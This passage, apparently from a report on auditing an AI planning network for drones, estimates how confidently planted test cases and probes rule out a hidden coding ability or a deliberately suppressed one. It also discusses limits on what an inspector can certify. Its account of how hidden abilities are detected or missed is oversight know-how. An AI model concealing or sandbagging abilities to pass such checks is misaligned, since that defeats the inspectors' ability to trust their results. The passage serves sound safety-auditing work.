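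The network solved none of the 500 problems, so the inspectors can be 95% confident that it would solve fewer than 0.6% of problems of the same kind under the same encodings. The 59 planted cases support a sensitivity of about 95%. If the probability of a hidden coding ability was 10% before the inspection, the clean result from the probes and the search lowers it to about 0.6%. If one in ten real mechanisms is of a kind that none of the planted networks has, and the procedure misses all of those, the probability falls only to 1.7%.

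The copy also learned to code slightly less well than the second planner, so the training gave no sign of a suppressed ability.

The statement's main weakness is that 30% of the pieces are unexplained. The developer can't delete them all because the network needs some of them to plan well. Giving both the number of pieces and the loss of performance makes it harder to quote only the more favorable figure.

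The developer also wanted the inspector to certify that the network has no general ability in language or planning. Certifying the claim about language would require a similar statement with its own tasks and planted cases. The inspector should refuse to sign any statement about general planning, because the network does plan, and nobody yet knows what to plant or search for to tell a general planner from a narrow one.

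The last clause is there because Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind's safety case for not specifying what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Goemans and colleagues similarly want a written procedure for revising a safety case when circumstances change. The inspector can check the conditions only on the day of signing. After that, the people who fly the drones have to check them, starting with whether the file on each drone still has the same checksum.
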